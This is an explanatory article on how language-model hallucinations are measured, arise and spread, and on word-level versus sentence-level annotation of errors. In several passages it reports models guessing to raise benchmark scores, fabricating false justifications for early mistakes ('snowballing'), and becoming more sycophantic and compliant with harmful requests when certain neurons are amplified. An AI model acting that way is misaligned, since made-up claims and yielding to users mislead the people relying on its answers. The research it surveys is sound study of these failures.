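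A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. OpenAI points out that a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how sure it is.

The choice of penalty can also hide large differences between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Argon got 50% of questions right and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43, because GPT-6 Astra guessed far more often. With a penalty of three points per error instead of one, the same answers would have given Argon a score above 25 and GPT-6 Astra one below 10.

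Those September figures come from an earlier version of the test. Argon's rate was 15% on that version and 4% on the revised one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, so rates from the two versions are not comparable. The Decoder reported rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1 on the older version. OpenAI's rate then fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the accompanying increase in accuracy modest, so most of the drop must have come from guessing less.

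### Invented references and real ones that don't fit

Some once-common hallucinations have almost disappeared from the newest models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely invented references, though some still did. Queen and Zou tested 50 published findings on 20 models in all, and classed invented references among the 22 that had "expired", meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Hallucination in niche subjects had weakened but not expired.

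References that older models invented are still in circulation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated that papers and preprints from 2025 in four large collections contained 146,932 hallucinated citations, according to preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). They looked for cited titles that don't exist and allowed for the apparent errors that the same search finds in papers from before language models. The 2025 papers and preprints predate the models that did well in Queen and Zou's test.

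A reference can also exist without supporting the claim attached to it. Detecting this kind of error requires reading the source and comparing it with the claim, not just looking up the title. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each followed by further turns of conversation. Models have to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves each source, including full PDFs, and checks whether it supports the claim. The best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%, though newer models would probably do better.

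## How a false statement arises and spreads during generation

Gaps in training data and scores that reward guessing make false statements more likely, but each false statement begins at a particular point in an answer. In the bridge answer, everything through "It opened in" agrees with the source, and "1937" is the first word that doesn't. If the model's tokenizer splits numbers into smaller tokens, the error may begin later, at the "7", because the correct year also starts with "193".

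Researchers can study that moment in two ways. They can look for signals that accompany errors, which establishes only a correlation, or they can test for a cause by changing something, such as a signal inside the model or an earlier sentence, and seeing whether the rest of the answer changes.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Suppose a user asks when the Harlan Bridge opened and supplies no source text. The model can give a year or decline to answer. The response seems to depend partly on whether the name is familiar.

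A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, examined these lists with sparse autoencoders, which break each list into a few simpler patterns that people can often interpret. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One pattern was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

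Adding the pattern for unknown names to the internal signals of the smaller chat model, which has 2 billion parameters, made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the pattern for known names reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model made up facts about a player who didn't exist.

These interventions show that the signals can control refusal. However, the added patterns were about twice as large as the model's whole internal list at that point, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary use. The effects were also weaker in the model with 9 billion parameters. Ferrando and colleagues also edited the smaller model so that it could no longer produce the pattern for unknown names, and refusals fell sharply. This test is more persuasive because it added nothing to the internal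 list.

The signals also affect recall. Models carry information from earlier tokens to later ones through an operation called attention, which some parts of the model use to collect facts about a name. Adding the signal for unknown names weakened attention even to known names.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but signals for a known name suppress this default. It declined to answer when asked about an unknown person called Michael Batkin, but when researchers activated the "known answer" signals, it fairly consistently answered that he played chess.

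The same thing can happen without any intervention if the model recognizes a name but has no other facts about the person. Recognizing the name suppresses the refusal, and the model gives a plausible guess. A model that had often read the words "Harlan Bridge", but never its opening year, might write "1937" for this reason. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The work therefore shows one way hallucinations arise in one model, but not how often they arise that way.

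### Neurons associated with hallucination

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that are more active when it hallucinates. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, excluding filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a simple classifier to recognize wrong answers from as few neurons as possible.

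The classifier needed fewer than one in 1,000 neurons. For Gemma 3 27B, it classified 83.6% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65.2% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, its accuracy was 95.9% for Gemma 3 27B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than with random neurons.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, follow misleading passages and comply with harmful requests. This is causal evidence that the neurons affect compliance, but not that they cause wrong answers to ordinary questions.

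A later test of that second possibility found little effect. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two small models and confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors. It reports the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

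Silencing the neurons did not make the answers more accurate. In Gemma, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and in MedGemma, a medical version, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of its drop was not specific to the chosen neurons. Of the 22 neurons that the search selected in Gemma, 19 were closely correlated with neurons it had left out, so a different set might have predicted errors about as well. The neurons are useful for predicting errors, but there is little evidence that hallucinations originate in them.

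### When memory overrides the source

In the original example, the model had the source text, which gave the right year. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "context inconsistency" for answers that rely on what the model learned in training and disregard or contradict the supplied text. The wrong year could be an example.

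The source and the model's memory both influence the probability of each next token. Suppose the model, without the source, would give "1937" a probability of 70% after "It opened in". With the source, the correct year, "1931", rises to 90% and "1937" falls to 8%. Always picking the most probable token would give "1931", but a random draw would give "1937" in about 8 of 100 answers. If the memory is stronger, or the model makes little use of the source, "1937" could remain the most probable token.

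A reader can't tell from the finished answer whether a wrong year came from the model's memory. A researcher could find out by changing the source to say 1925 and generating many new answers. If the model kept writing "1937", the year would probably come from memory. Lewis and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping Wikipedia editions.

Models generally followed misleading passages more often when Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons they had chosen, and less often when they suppressed those neurons. They counted following a false passage as a fault, but in a summary the same behaviour counts as faithfulness. Suppressing these neurons to prevent factual errors could therefore make a model more likely to replace a date in its source with one from memory.

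### Snowballing

Once "1937" is in the answer, the model predicts every later token from text that includes it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave the name "snowballing" to cases where a model makes an early mistake and then adds false claims to justify it.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" reports a test of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through any steps. ChatGPT's average accuracy was 39.9%, and GPT-4's was 16.6%. In one case, GPT-4 wrongly answered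 that 9677 was not prime and then falsely claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677.

Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its own false claims in a new session. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Lack of knowledge therefore seems a poor explanation for most of these claims. But every claim in the test was false, so a model inclined to answer "No" would have done well without checking.

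Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. This supports the idea that committing to an answer too early causes errors, but the models also had more tokens in which to work out the answer, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which makes it easier to avoid committing too early.

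### Whether one error causes the next

Sentence-level labels also show errors clustering within answers. In the English part of *ANAH*, 58.5% of sentences contained a hallucination if an earlier sentence did, compared with 14.6% if none did. The Chinese figures were 52.5% and 17.2%. The paper presents this as confirmation that hallucinations accumulate, but the comparison mixes answers from two sources with very different hallucination rates. GPT-3.5 wrote half of the answers with a reference document, and 8.8% of its English sentences contained hallucinations. An early version of InternLM-7B wrote the other half without a reference, and 57.0% of its English sentences did.

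An early error is therefore a sign that InternLM wrote the answer, which makes further errors more likely even if the first one has no effect. A simple calculation shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose each model wrote equally many answers of two sentences, and errors in the first sentence had no influence on the second:

| | Hallucination rate after an earlier hallucination | Hallucination rate after none |
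|---|---|---|
| *ANAH*, English answers | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Mixing two sources, with no spread of errors | 50.5% | 24.3% |

Mixing the sources could thus account for much of the gap. The rest might come from real accumulation or from some topics being harder than others.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared claims within each model's own answers. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio was highest in the largest model. The pattern also held in answers that contained both kinds of claim, which makes topic difficulty a less likely explanation. This correlation does not show that one unsupported claim causes the next, since obscure details may come next to each other.

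On one set of open questions, the unsupported share rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest model. The larger model was more accurate throughout, but its answers got worse faster in relative terms. The statement in the paper's abstract that bigger language models are less reliable refers to this faster decline.

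Chakrabarti also intervened after a model had made its first error. A stronger model scored the possible next tokens, and where its scores differed sharply from the original model's, the procedure lowered the probability of tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly or unusually little. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. Choices made after an error evidently affect later claims, but some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Because the first error stayed in place, the experiment could not measure its effects.

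A more direct test is to plant an error and measure the accuracy of what follows. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o continue biographies from either its original first sentence or a falsified one, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day. The accuracy of the second sentence barely changed, from 92.0% with the original opening to 91.5% with the false one. Accuracy over all the later sentences was 90.8% and 91.2%, respectively. Longer biographies were less accurate, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it knew well.

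Planted errors did spread in a different task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. They altered the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Each new step counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

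The two results are compatible. An actor's films can stay the same when the birth date is slightly wrong, but a model that wrongly says a prime number isn't prime needs a false factorization to justify its answer. Sinha and colleagues also planted many errors, not just one. A single mistake is probably most harmful when later statements have to agree with it.

Models may also repeat a mistake directly. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation, and more than 75% of their own wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The models became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

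A model can still be misled by a mistake it has recognized. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft solution to a number puzzle and selected the cases where they correctly judged it to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without the draft. This is a reason to remove a wrong passage before the model continues, rather than leave it in and add a correction.

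### The first hallucinated token

If later words follow from an early mistake, they may show less sign of uncertainty than the word where it began. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over every possible next token, and *p* is the probability of each token. If ten different years are equally likely after "It opened in", the entropy is 2.30. If one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, the entropy is 0.20.

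Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured token entropy in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators had marked hallucinated spans. They used answers from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B and recalculated the token probabilities. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated span from tokens outside these spans with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Snel and Oh call these later tokens "conditional" because they depend on the hallucinated words before them.

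The traffic figure illustrates why. Many words could follow "412 metres long and", so entropy may be high when the model begins the next phrase with "carries". After "about 9,000 cars a", "day" is almost certain, whether or not the number is right. Entropy might rise again at "9,000", but an average over many spans could hide that rise.

Chakrabarti found a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3 models. Entropy jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token.

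Both findings are correlations. High entropy doesn't prove that a token is wrong, since a sentence can have many true continuations. In Snel and Oh's data, the strength of the signal varied widely between answers. The result also depends on where annotators start each span. If an annotator marks "in 1937" instead of "1937", the first hallucinated token becomes "in", which the model may have predicted with little uncertainty.

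### Labels for errors that depend on other errors

Suppose the bridge answer went on to say that the bridge "turned 50 in 1987". According to the source, it turned 50 in 1981, so an annotator using ordinary word-level labels would give "1937" and "1987" the same mark. But there was only one original mistake, because the second year follows correctly from the first. An editor who corrected only "1937" to "1931" would leave an answer in which the bridge opened in 1931 and turned 50 in 1987.

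An annotator could record this link because simple arithmetic connects the two years. No such calculation connects the wrong year to the traffic figure that comes later in the answer, and the model might have added that figure even if the year had been correct. To test this, a researcher could replace "1937" with "1931", have the model continue many times from each version, and compare how often an unsupported traffic figure appears. Annotators usually have only the finished text, so their labels can show where an error begins and which statements logically depend on it, but not what caused the model to write those statements.

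## What word-level labels show that sentence-level labels hide

Unlike a sentence-level label, a word-level label marks "1937", not "opened", as the first error in the bridge answer. How much this added precision matters depends on how the two kinds of label relate.

### From word labels to sentence labels and back

Give each word a label *y*, which is 1 if the word belongs to a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't. If a sentence of *n* words counts as hallucinated whenever any of its words does, its label *Y* is the largest of its word labels:

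*Y* = max(*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ)

The word labels therefore determine the sentence label, and the same rule gives a label for a whole answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this rule to RAGTruth, counting a response as hallucinated if annotators marked at least one span in it.

The rule doesn't fit every scheme. Alansari and Luqman have a separate class, "partially hallucinated", for answers that get the main question right but add invented facts. The bridge answer would belong to that class if the user had asked who designed the bridge, but not if they had asked when it opened. The wrong words are the same in both cases, so word labels alone don't determine the class.

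A sentence label determines the word labels only when the sentence contains no wrong words. If *Y* is 0, every word label is 0, so the label on the first sentence about the bridge gives the labels for all eight of its words. If *Y* is 1, at least one word is wrong, but the label doesn't show which words or how many. The third sentence has 12 words, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of word labels. A sentence label of 1 rules out only the pattern with all zeros, which leaves 4,095.

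Most of these patterns are implausible because grammar ties words into phrases. No annotator would mark only "It", "and" and "a", for example. If the error is one unbroken span, only 78 patterns remain. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) provides figures for a rougher but more realistic estimate. In RAGTruth, the probability that a word is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous word is hallucinated and 0.006 if it isn't. If each word's label depended only on the one before it, knowing that a 12-word sentence contains a hallucination would leave as much uncertainty about which words are wrong as a choice among about 42 equally likely patterns.

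A reader can narrow the choice further by comparing the third sentence with the source and picking out the traffic figure. So a sentence label hides the location of an error only from someone who lacks the source or doesn't want to repeat the check. Word labels are useful mostly because they save this work for human readers and for programs that learn from the labels. The 12 bits of information they contain can be recovered, at least in part, without them.

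### Copying a sentence's verdict onto its words

Someone who had only the verdicts on the three bridge sentences could make word labels by copying each verdict onto every word in its sentence. This would mark all 16 words in the two positive sentences as hallucinated, although only 7 belong to hallucinations. The 9 words marked wrongly would include "opened" and "412 metres long".

Developers have trained detectors on labels made this way. In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) built a small model that estimates how well the retrieved text supports each token of an answer. For the training labels, they had GPT-4-turbo list the source sentences that supported each sentence of an answer. If it listed none, every token in the sentence counted as hallucinated. GPT-4-turbo also judged each answer as a whole, and when its two judgements conflicted, the researchers sent the example back to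 it up to three times. Fewer than 2% of examples still conflicted, mostly because of partly supported sentences. The researchers labelled every token in those sentences "not supported".

In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) tested a token-level detector on two datasets, one of which, HalluRAG, has only sentence-level labels. For HalluRAG, they marked every token in each hallucinated sentence as hallucinated and called the results pseudo-labels. Their detector did better than its rivals on HalluRAG, and they take this as a sign that it is robust to coarse labels. But a detector would lose points on this test for correctly clearing an accurate phrase in a hallucinated sentence, such as "412 metres long", so a high score is weak evidence that a detector can locate errors within a sentence.

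Luna's handling of long sources shows why it is useful to score parts of a sentence separately. When a source is too long for the model, Luna cuts it into windows and checks the answer against each one. In the paper's example, an answer says that Washington, D.C., is the capital of the US and that it was founded in 1791. One window supports the first part and another supports the second, but no window supports both, so a single verdict per window would reject the answer every time. Luna instead takes each token's best score across the windows, then uses the lowest of these as the score for the answer, and the answer passes. Luna's training labels never varied within a sentence, though, so they contained no direct examples of sentences that were only partly supported.

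A detector can also be right about a sentence for the wrong reason. If it flags "412" in the third sentence but misses the traffic figure, it still classifies the sentence correctly, and only a comparison with word-level labels shows the mistake. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers from models that use software tools, takes span-level scores as its main measure for this reason. Its response-level scores show only whether a detector recognizes that an answer contains an error.

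### The effect of length

A single verdict becomes less informative as an answer gets longer. If each claim has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, an answer with *k* claims contains at least one error with a probability of

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

| Error rate per claim | Answers of 5 claims with an error | Answers of 50 claims with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 63.6% |
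| 10% | 41.0% | 99.5% |

A model that makes errors in 1% of its claims and writes 50 claims per answer would produce about four times as many hallucinated answers as a model that makes errors in 2% of its claims and writes five per answer. Ranking the models by their share of hallucinated answers is right for a reader who needs an answer without any errors, but it misleads a developer who wants to know which model's claims are more reliable. Neither the reader nor the developer would see much change in this measure if the error rate in 50-claim answers fell from 20% to 10% of claims, because nearly all the answers would still contain an error.

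Real errors tend to cluster, as Chakrabarti found, so fewer answers contain an error than if errors were independent. The error rate also rises with length, which has the opposite effect. In the biography experiments by Zhao and colleagues, about 5.5% of claims were wrong when they asked for 100 words and 9.5% when the biographies ran to around 500. For descriptions of other subjects, the rise was smaller, from 1.9% to 3.1%. The table therefore shows how strong the effect of length can be but doesn't predict the rate for a particular model.

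Counting hallucinated spans instead of hallucinated responses can reverse the ranking of two models. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares six models on the same 2,965 prompts. Llama-2-13B gave fewer hallucinated responses than the smaller Llama-2-7B, 1,677 against 1,832, but its responses contained 15% more hallucinated spans, 3,799 against 3,302. The larger model had more spans only when describing businesses from structured data, and had fewer in question answering and news summaries. On the data task, the gap in hallucinated responses was much smaller than the gap in spans, 983 responses against 888, and response-level labels would give little hint of what went wrong.

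A small share of hallucinated tokens can also affect most groups of answers. In *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-8B answered each question in a set of financial questions eight times. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, but 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one hallucinated answer.

### How much of an answer is wrong

In two datasets, the share of words that are hallucinated is much smaller than the share of answers that contain a hallucination. In the HalluWord benchmark, Shi and colleagues found hallucinations in 57.06% of the answers about images, but only 8.53% of the words were hallucinated. On average, each hallucinated answer had about 1.45 marked words. In RAGTruth, whose responses average 131 words, Niu and colleagues report hallucinations in 43.1% of responses, while Itkin counted 5.6% of the words as hallucinated.

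If hallucinated answers are about as long as the others, roughly one word in seven is wrong in a hallucinated HalluWord answer, and one in eight in a hallucinated RAGTruth response. Labeling every word in such an answer as hallucinated would therefore mislabel most of them. Hallucinated responses are probably somewhat longer than average, which would make the share of wrong words even smaller.

Word rates are also biased, because they depend on how many correct words surround an error, so a model could lower its rate just by being wordier. In HalluWord, LLaVA-1.5-7B had nearly twice the word rate of InternVL2-4B, 15.58% against 8.03%, although their answer-level rates were much closer, at 71.27% and 64.87%. Some of this gap may arise because LLaVA often answers in a single word. If a picture shows two chairs, the same mistake gives a word rate of 100% in the answer "Three" but 25% in "There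 are three chairs".

Word-level labels also show where in a sentence errors fall. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled the individual parts of sentences in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words. It was also much higher for numbers (36.2%) and nouns (33.6%) than for prepositions and similar words (11.7%). Sentence-level labels could not reveal either pattern. These differences are partly due to the labelling rule, though, because it counts neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, and sentences in biographies often open with a pronoun.

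### Single words or phrases

Itkin converted RAGTruth's marked spans into a label for each word and found 13,277 unbroken runs of hallucinated words. The paper calls the labeled units tokens, but they are whole words. The median run was 5 words long and the mean was 9.4. Single words made up only 10.5% of the runs, and 9.2% of the runs were longer than 20 words. Knowing the previous word's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about a word's own label, and knowing the labels on both sides removes 91%.

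The length of an annotator's mark depends partly on habit, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem for using phrases rather than single words as the unit. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the source recommends an ultrasound between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures, and the model's answer gives 20 and 32 weeks. The annotators marked all 11 words of "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", although only the two numbers conflict with the source.

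HalluWord instructs annotators to mark the smallest word that carries the error, so an annotator would presumably mark only "20" and "32", as two separate one-word runs. This rule only partly explains why HalluWord has so few marked words per hallucinated answer, because its answers are also far shorter than RAGTruth's and concern images.

The number of words marked also depends on the kind of error. A contradiction is often confined to one word, such as "1937". An unsupported addition usually covers several. No single word in "carries about 9,000 cars a day" is the wrong one, and replacing "9,000" with another number would leave the claim just as unsupported. Niu and colleagues found considerably more baseless information than conflict in RAGTruth, so the long runs of marked words probably reflect the kinds of error in the dataset as well as the way they were marked.

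Assuming that errors come in phrases can also cause mistakes. Furumai and colleagues adjust their detector's scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label, because human annotators usually mark several tokens in a row. This suits the traffic figure, but it could remove a correct warning on "1937" if the words on either side look safe.

It makes sense to keep the annotators' original spans and derive word labels from them when needed. Word labels alone don't mark the boundary between two adjacent errors, which may be one reason Itkin counted 13,277 runs where Niu and colleagues counted 14,289 spans. Word-based scores also give a 20-word span twenty times the weight of a wrong year, regardless of how serious each error is.

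### Checking claims instead of words

The main alternative to marking words is to split the text into claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this approach popular for long answers. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators revised the list. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts:

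*f*(*y*) = supported facts in *y* / all facts in *y*

A system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write.

The early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Its biographies averaged 34.7 facts and scored 58.3% overall. At that error rate, almost every biography would fail a test that allowed no errors. Min and colleagues give the example of two answers that score 66.7% and 10.0% on their measure but would both get zero on such a test.

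In the bridge example, the third sentence splits into two claims, "The Harlan Bridge is 412 metres long" and "The Harlan Bridge carries about 9,000 cars a day". The whole answer scores 50% because two of its four claims are supported. Counting claims has some advantages over counting words. A checker can look up a complete statement, but "9,000" means nothing by itself. Counting claims also gives the wrong year and the traffic figure equal weight, whereas counting words gives the traffic figure six times the weight of the year. Padding a claim with extra words doesn't change the score.

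The weakness of this method is how it splits text into claims. If the program divides the traffic claim into "the bridge carries cars" and "the number of cars is about 9,000 a day", and the source supports neither, the score falls from 50% to 40% although the answer hasn't changed. Splitting can also drop the link between two claims. In "The bridge opened in 1931 because Ruth Okafor designed it", the source supports both halves but not "because". A program that outputs only the two halves would pass the sentence, but an annotator could mark "because" as unsupported.

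*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists what later researchers expect of a good split: each claim should be checkable, the claims together should cover every verifiable fact, and each should make sense when read alone. The last requirement means replacing pronouns with names, so the claims contain words that are not in the original sentence. In the third sentence of the bridge answer, "It" belongs to both claims, "and" belongs to neither, and the name that replaces "It", "The Harlan Bridge", comes from two sentences earlier. A list of verdicts on rewritten claims therefore doesn't show which words to correct in the original sentence.

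Researchers have found several ways back to the words:

- **Matching the wording.** *LAQuer* (2025) looks for each claim's words in the original sentence. This should work well as long as each claim comes from a single sentence and doesn't paraphrase it.
- **Asking a language model.** *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition to locate hallucinations, prompts a model to find the words that gave rise to each false fact. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o do a similar job for their biographies and then checked its work by hand. From "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", they got one true fact and one false one, and marked only "Ramos Mejia".
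- **Narrowing a false claim.** Even a false claim is often mostly right. Li and colleagues give the example "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", where only the percentage is wrong. Their system marks the smallest part responsible for the error, but if it can't isolate that part reliably, it marks the whole claim.

The last method brings back a smaller version of the copying problem, because whenever the system falls back on marking the whole claim, it may also mark correct words.

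Some recent claim-based methods stay closer to the original text. The splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026) require the program to copy the main verb or relational phrase from the sentence. *ElementCheck* (2026) avoids full splitting and checks factual elements of the sentence instead, on the grounds that splitting adds cost and makes results less stable. Claims are the better unit for deciding whether something is true and for comparing models, but words are needed to show where in the answer the problem is. A system can therefore check claims and mark the result on words, provided that it keeps track of which words each claim came from.

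### When a sentence label is enough

A sentence-level label loses very little information about "It opened in 1937", because the sentence makes only one claim and anyone who checks the source will find the error at once. It loses the most in long sentences that combine several facts, like many in ChatGPT's biographies.

The exact location of an error also doesn't matter if it wouldn't change how the error is handled. A program that withholds any answer containing a hallucination needs only response-level labels, and one that deletes every sentence containing a hallucination needs only sentence-level labels. The second program would delete the correct length of the bridge along with the traffic figure, which may be acceptable when mistakes are dangerous and the lost detail is easy to find elsewhere.

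Some detectors can't use labels finer than one per response. The method in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* calculates its warning signs from a graph of the entire response, so it has to be trained on response-level labels, even though these discard the type and severity of each marked span. A company that wants to know how many of its users receive an answer with at least one error also needs the share of hallucinated answers. But an editor who wants to delete "and carries about 9,000 cars a day" and keep the rest of the sentence needs word-level labels, or has to repeat the annotator's work.

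## How hallucinated words are annotated

Datasets with word-level labels differ in what annotators check answers against, what counts as an error, and how much of an incorrect claim annotators mark, so the same answer can be labeled quite differently.

### From an answer to a set of labels

Annotation starts with choosing a reference to check answers against. Niu and colleagues check the answers in RAGTruth only against the text that the model received, so added information counts as a hallucination even if it is true. They also tag additions that may be true, so other researchers can exclude them. The tag covers 1,928 of the dataset's 14,289 spans (13.5%) and would probably also apply to the traffic figure for the Harlan Bridge.

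A reference can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees to use it. In one RAGTruth task, models described restaurants and bars from structured data with some empty fields. Models often read an empty field as "no" and reported, for example, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination but give it a separate tag. On this task, GPT-4 produced 354 hallucinated spans and GPT-3.5 produced 384. Excluding the spans that come from empty fields widens the gap, with 145 for GPT-4 and 315 for GPT-3.5.

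The annotator then compares each claim in the answer with the reference, marks the words at fault and, in many schemes, gives each mark a type. RAGTruth separates conflicts from baseless information and divides each into evident and subtle cases. One news article reported that most of a group of injured people had travelled to Kathmandu by road, but a model generated a summary in which they were airlifted, which is an evident conflict. A recipe called for onions and a model wrote "cooked onions", which is subtle baseless information. Both errors in the bridge answer are evident.

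In Scarecrow, the annotation scheme from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), annotators choose one of ten error types, rate the severity and explain the error in words. Severity ratings would partly address Reiter's objection that a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish dangerous mistakes from trivial ones, but they take extra time.

Several annotators usually label each answer, and someone has to combine their marks. Suppose one marks "carries about 9,000 cars", another "about 9,000 cars a day" and a third only "9,000". This is the share of annotators who marked each word:

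| carries | about | 9,000 | cars | a | day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A majority vote on each word labels "about 9,000 cars" as hallucinated, though none of the three annotators marked exactly that phrase. Requiring all three to agree labels only "9,000", and counting every mark labels all six words. The dataset in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) has three annotators per answer and takes a majority vote on each token. RAGTruth has two annotators per answer and adds a third review if they differ considerably.

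### How much of a claim to mark

Shi and colleagues' instructions for HalluWord illustrate the smallest-word rule with a picture of a dog without a collar. If the answer is "A dog wears a red collar", annotators mark only "collar". They mark a whole phrase only if marking a single word would lose the meaning, as with some names and relations such as "in front of". If an answer wrongly begins with "Yes", they mark both that word and the false detail after it.

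For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the spans that contain hallucinated information, but their paper doesn't specify how long a span should be. Their ultrasound example has 11 marked words for two wrong numbers, which suggests that annotators could mark whole phrases.

Other rules also require the smallest possible span but define it in different ways. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, annotators mark the smallest spans that would have to change for the answer to agree with its source. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenHD, a system for finding errors mainly in solutions to mathematics problems. Under its rubric, human annotators should mark a minimal span or, if the error is a single value, the smallest clause that makes the error understandable.

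Here is how these rules might apply to the bridge answer:

| Rule | Wrong year | Traffic claim | Words marked, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest word carrying the error (HalluWord) | "1937" | "9,000" or "cars" | 2 |
| Smallest text to change (*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*) | "1937" | "and carries about 9,000 cars a day" | 8 |
| Whole phrase (as in RAGTruth's example) | "opened in 1937" | "carries about 9,000 cars a day" | 9 |
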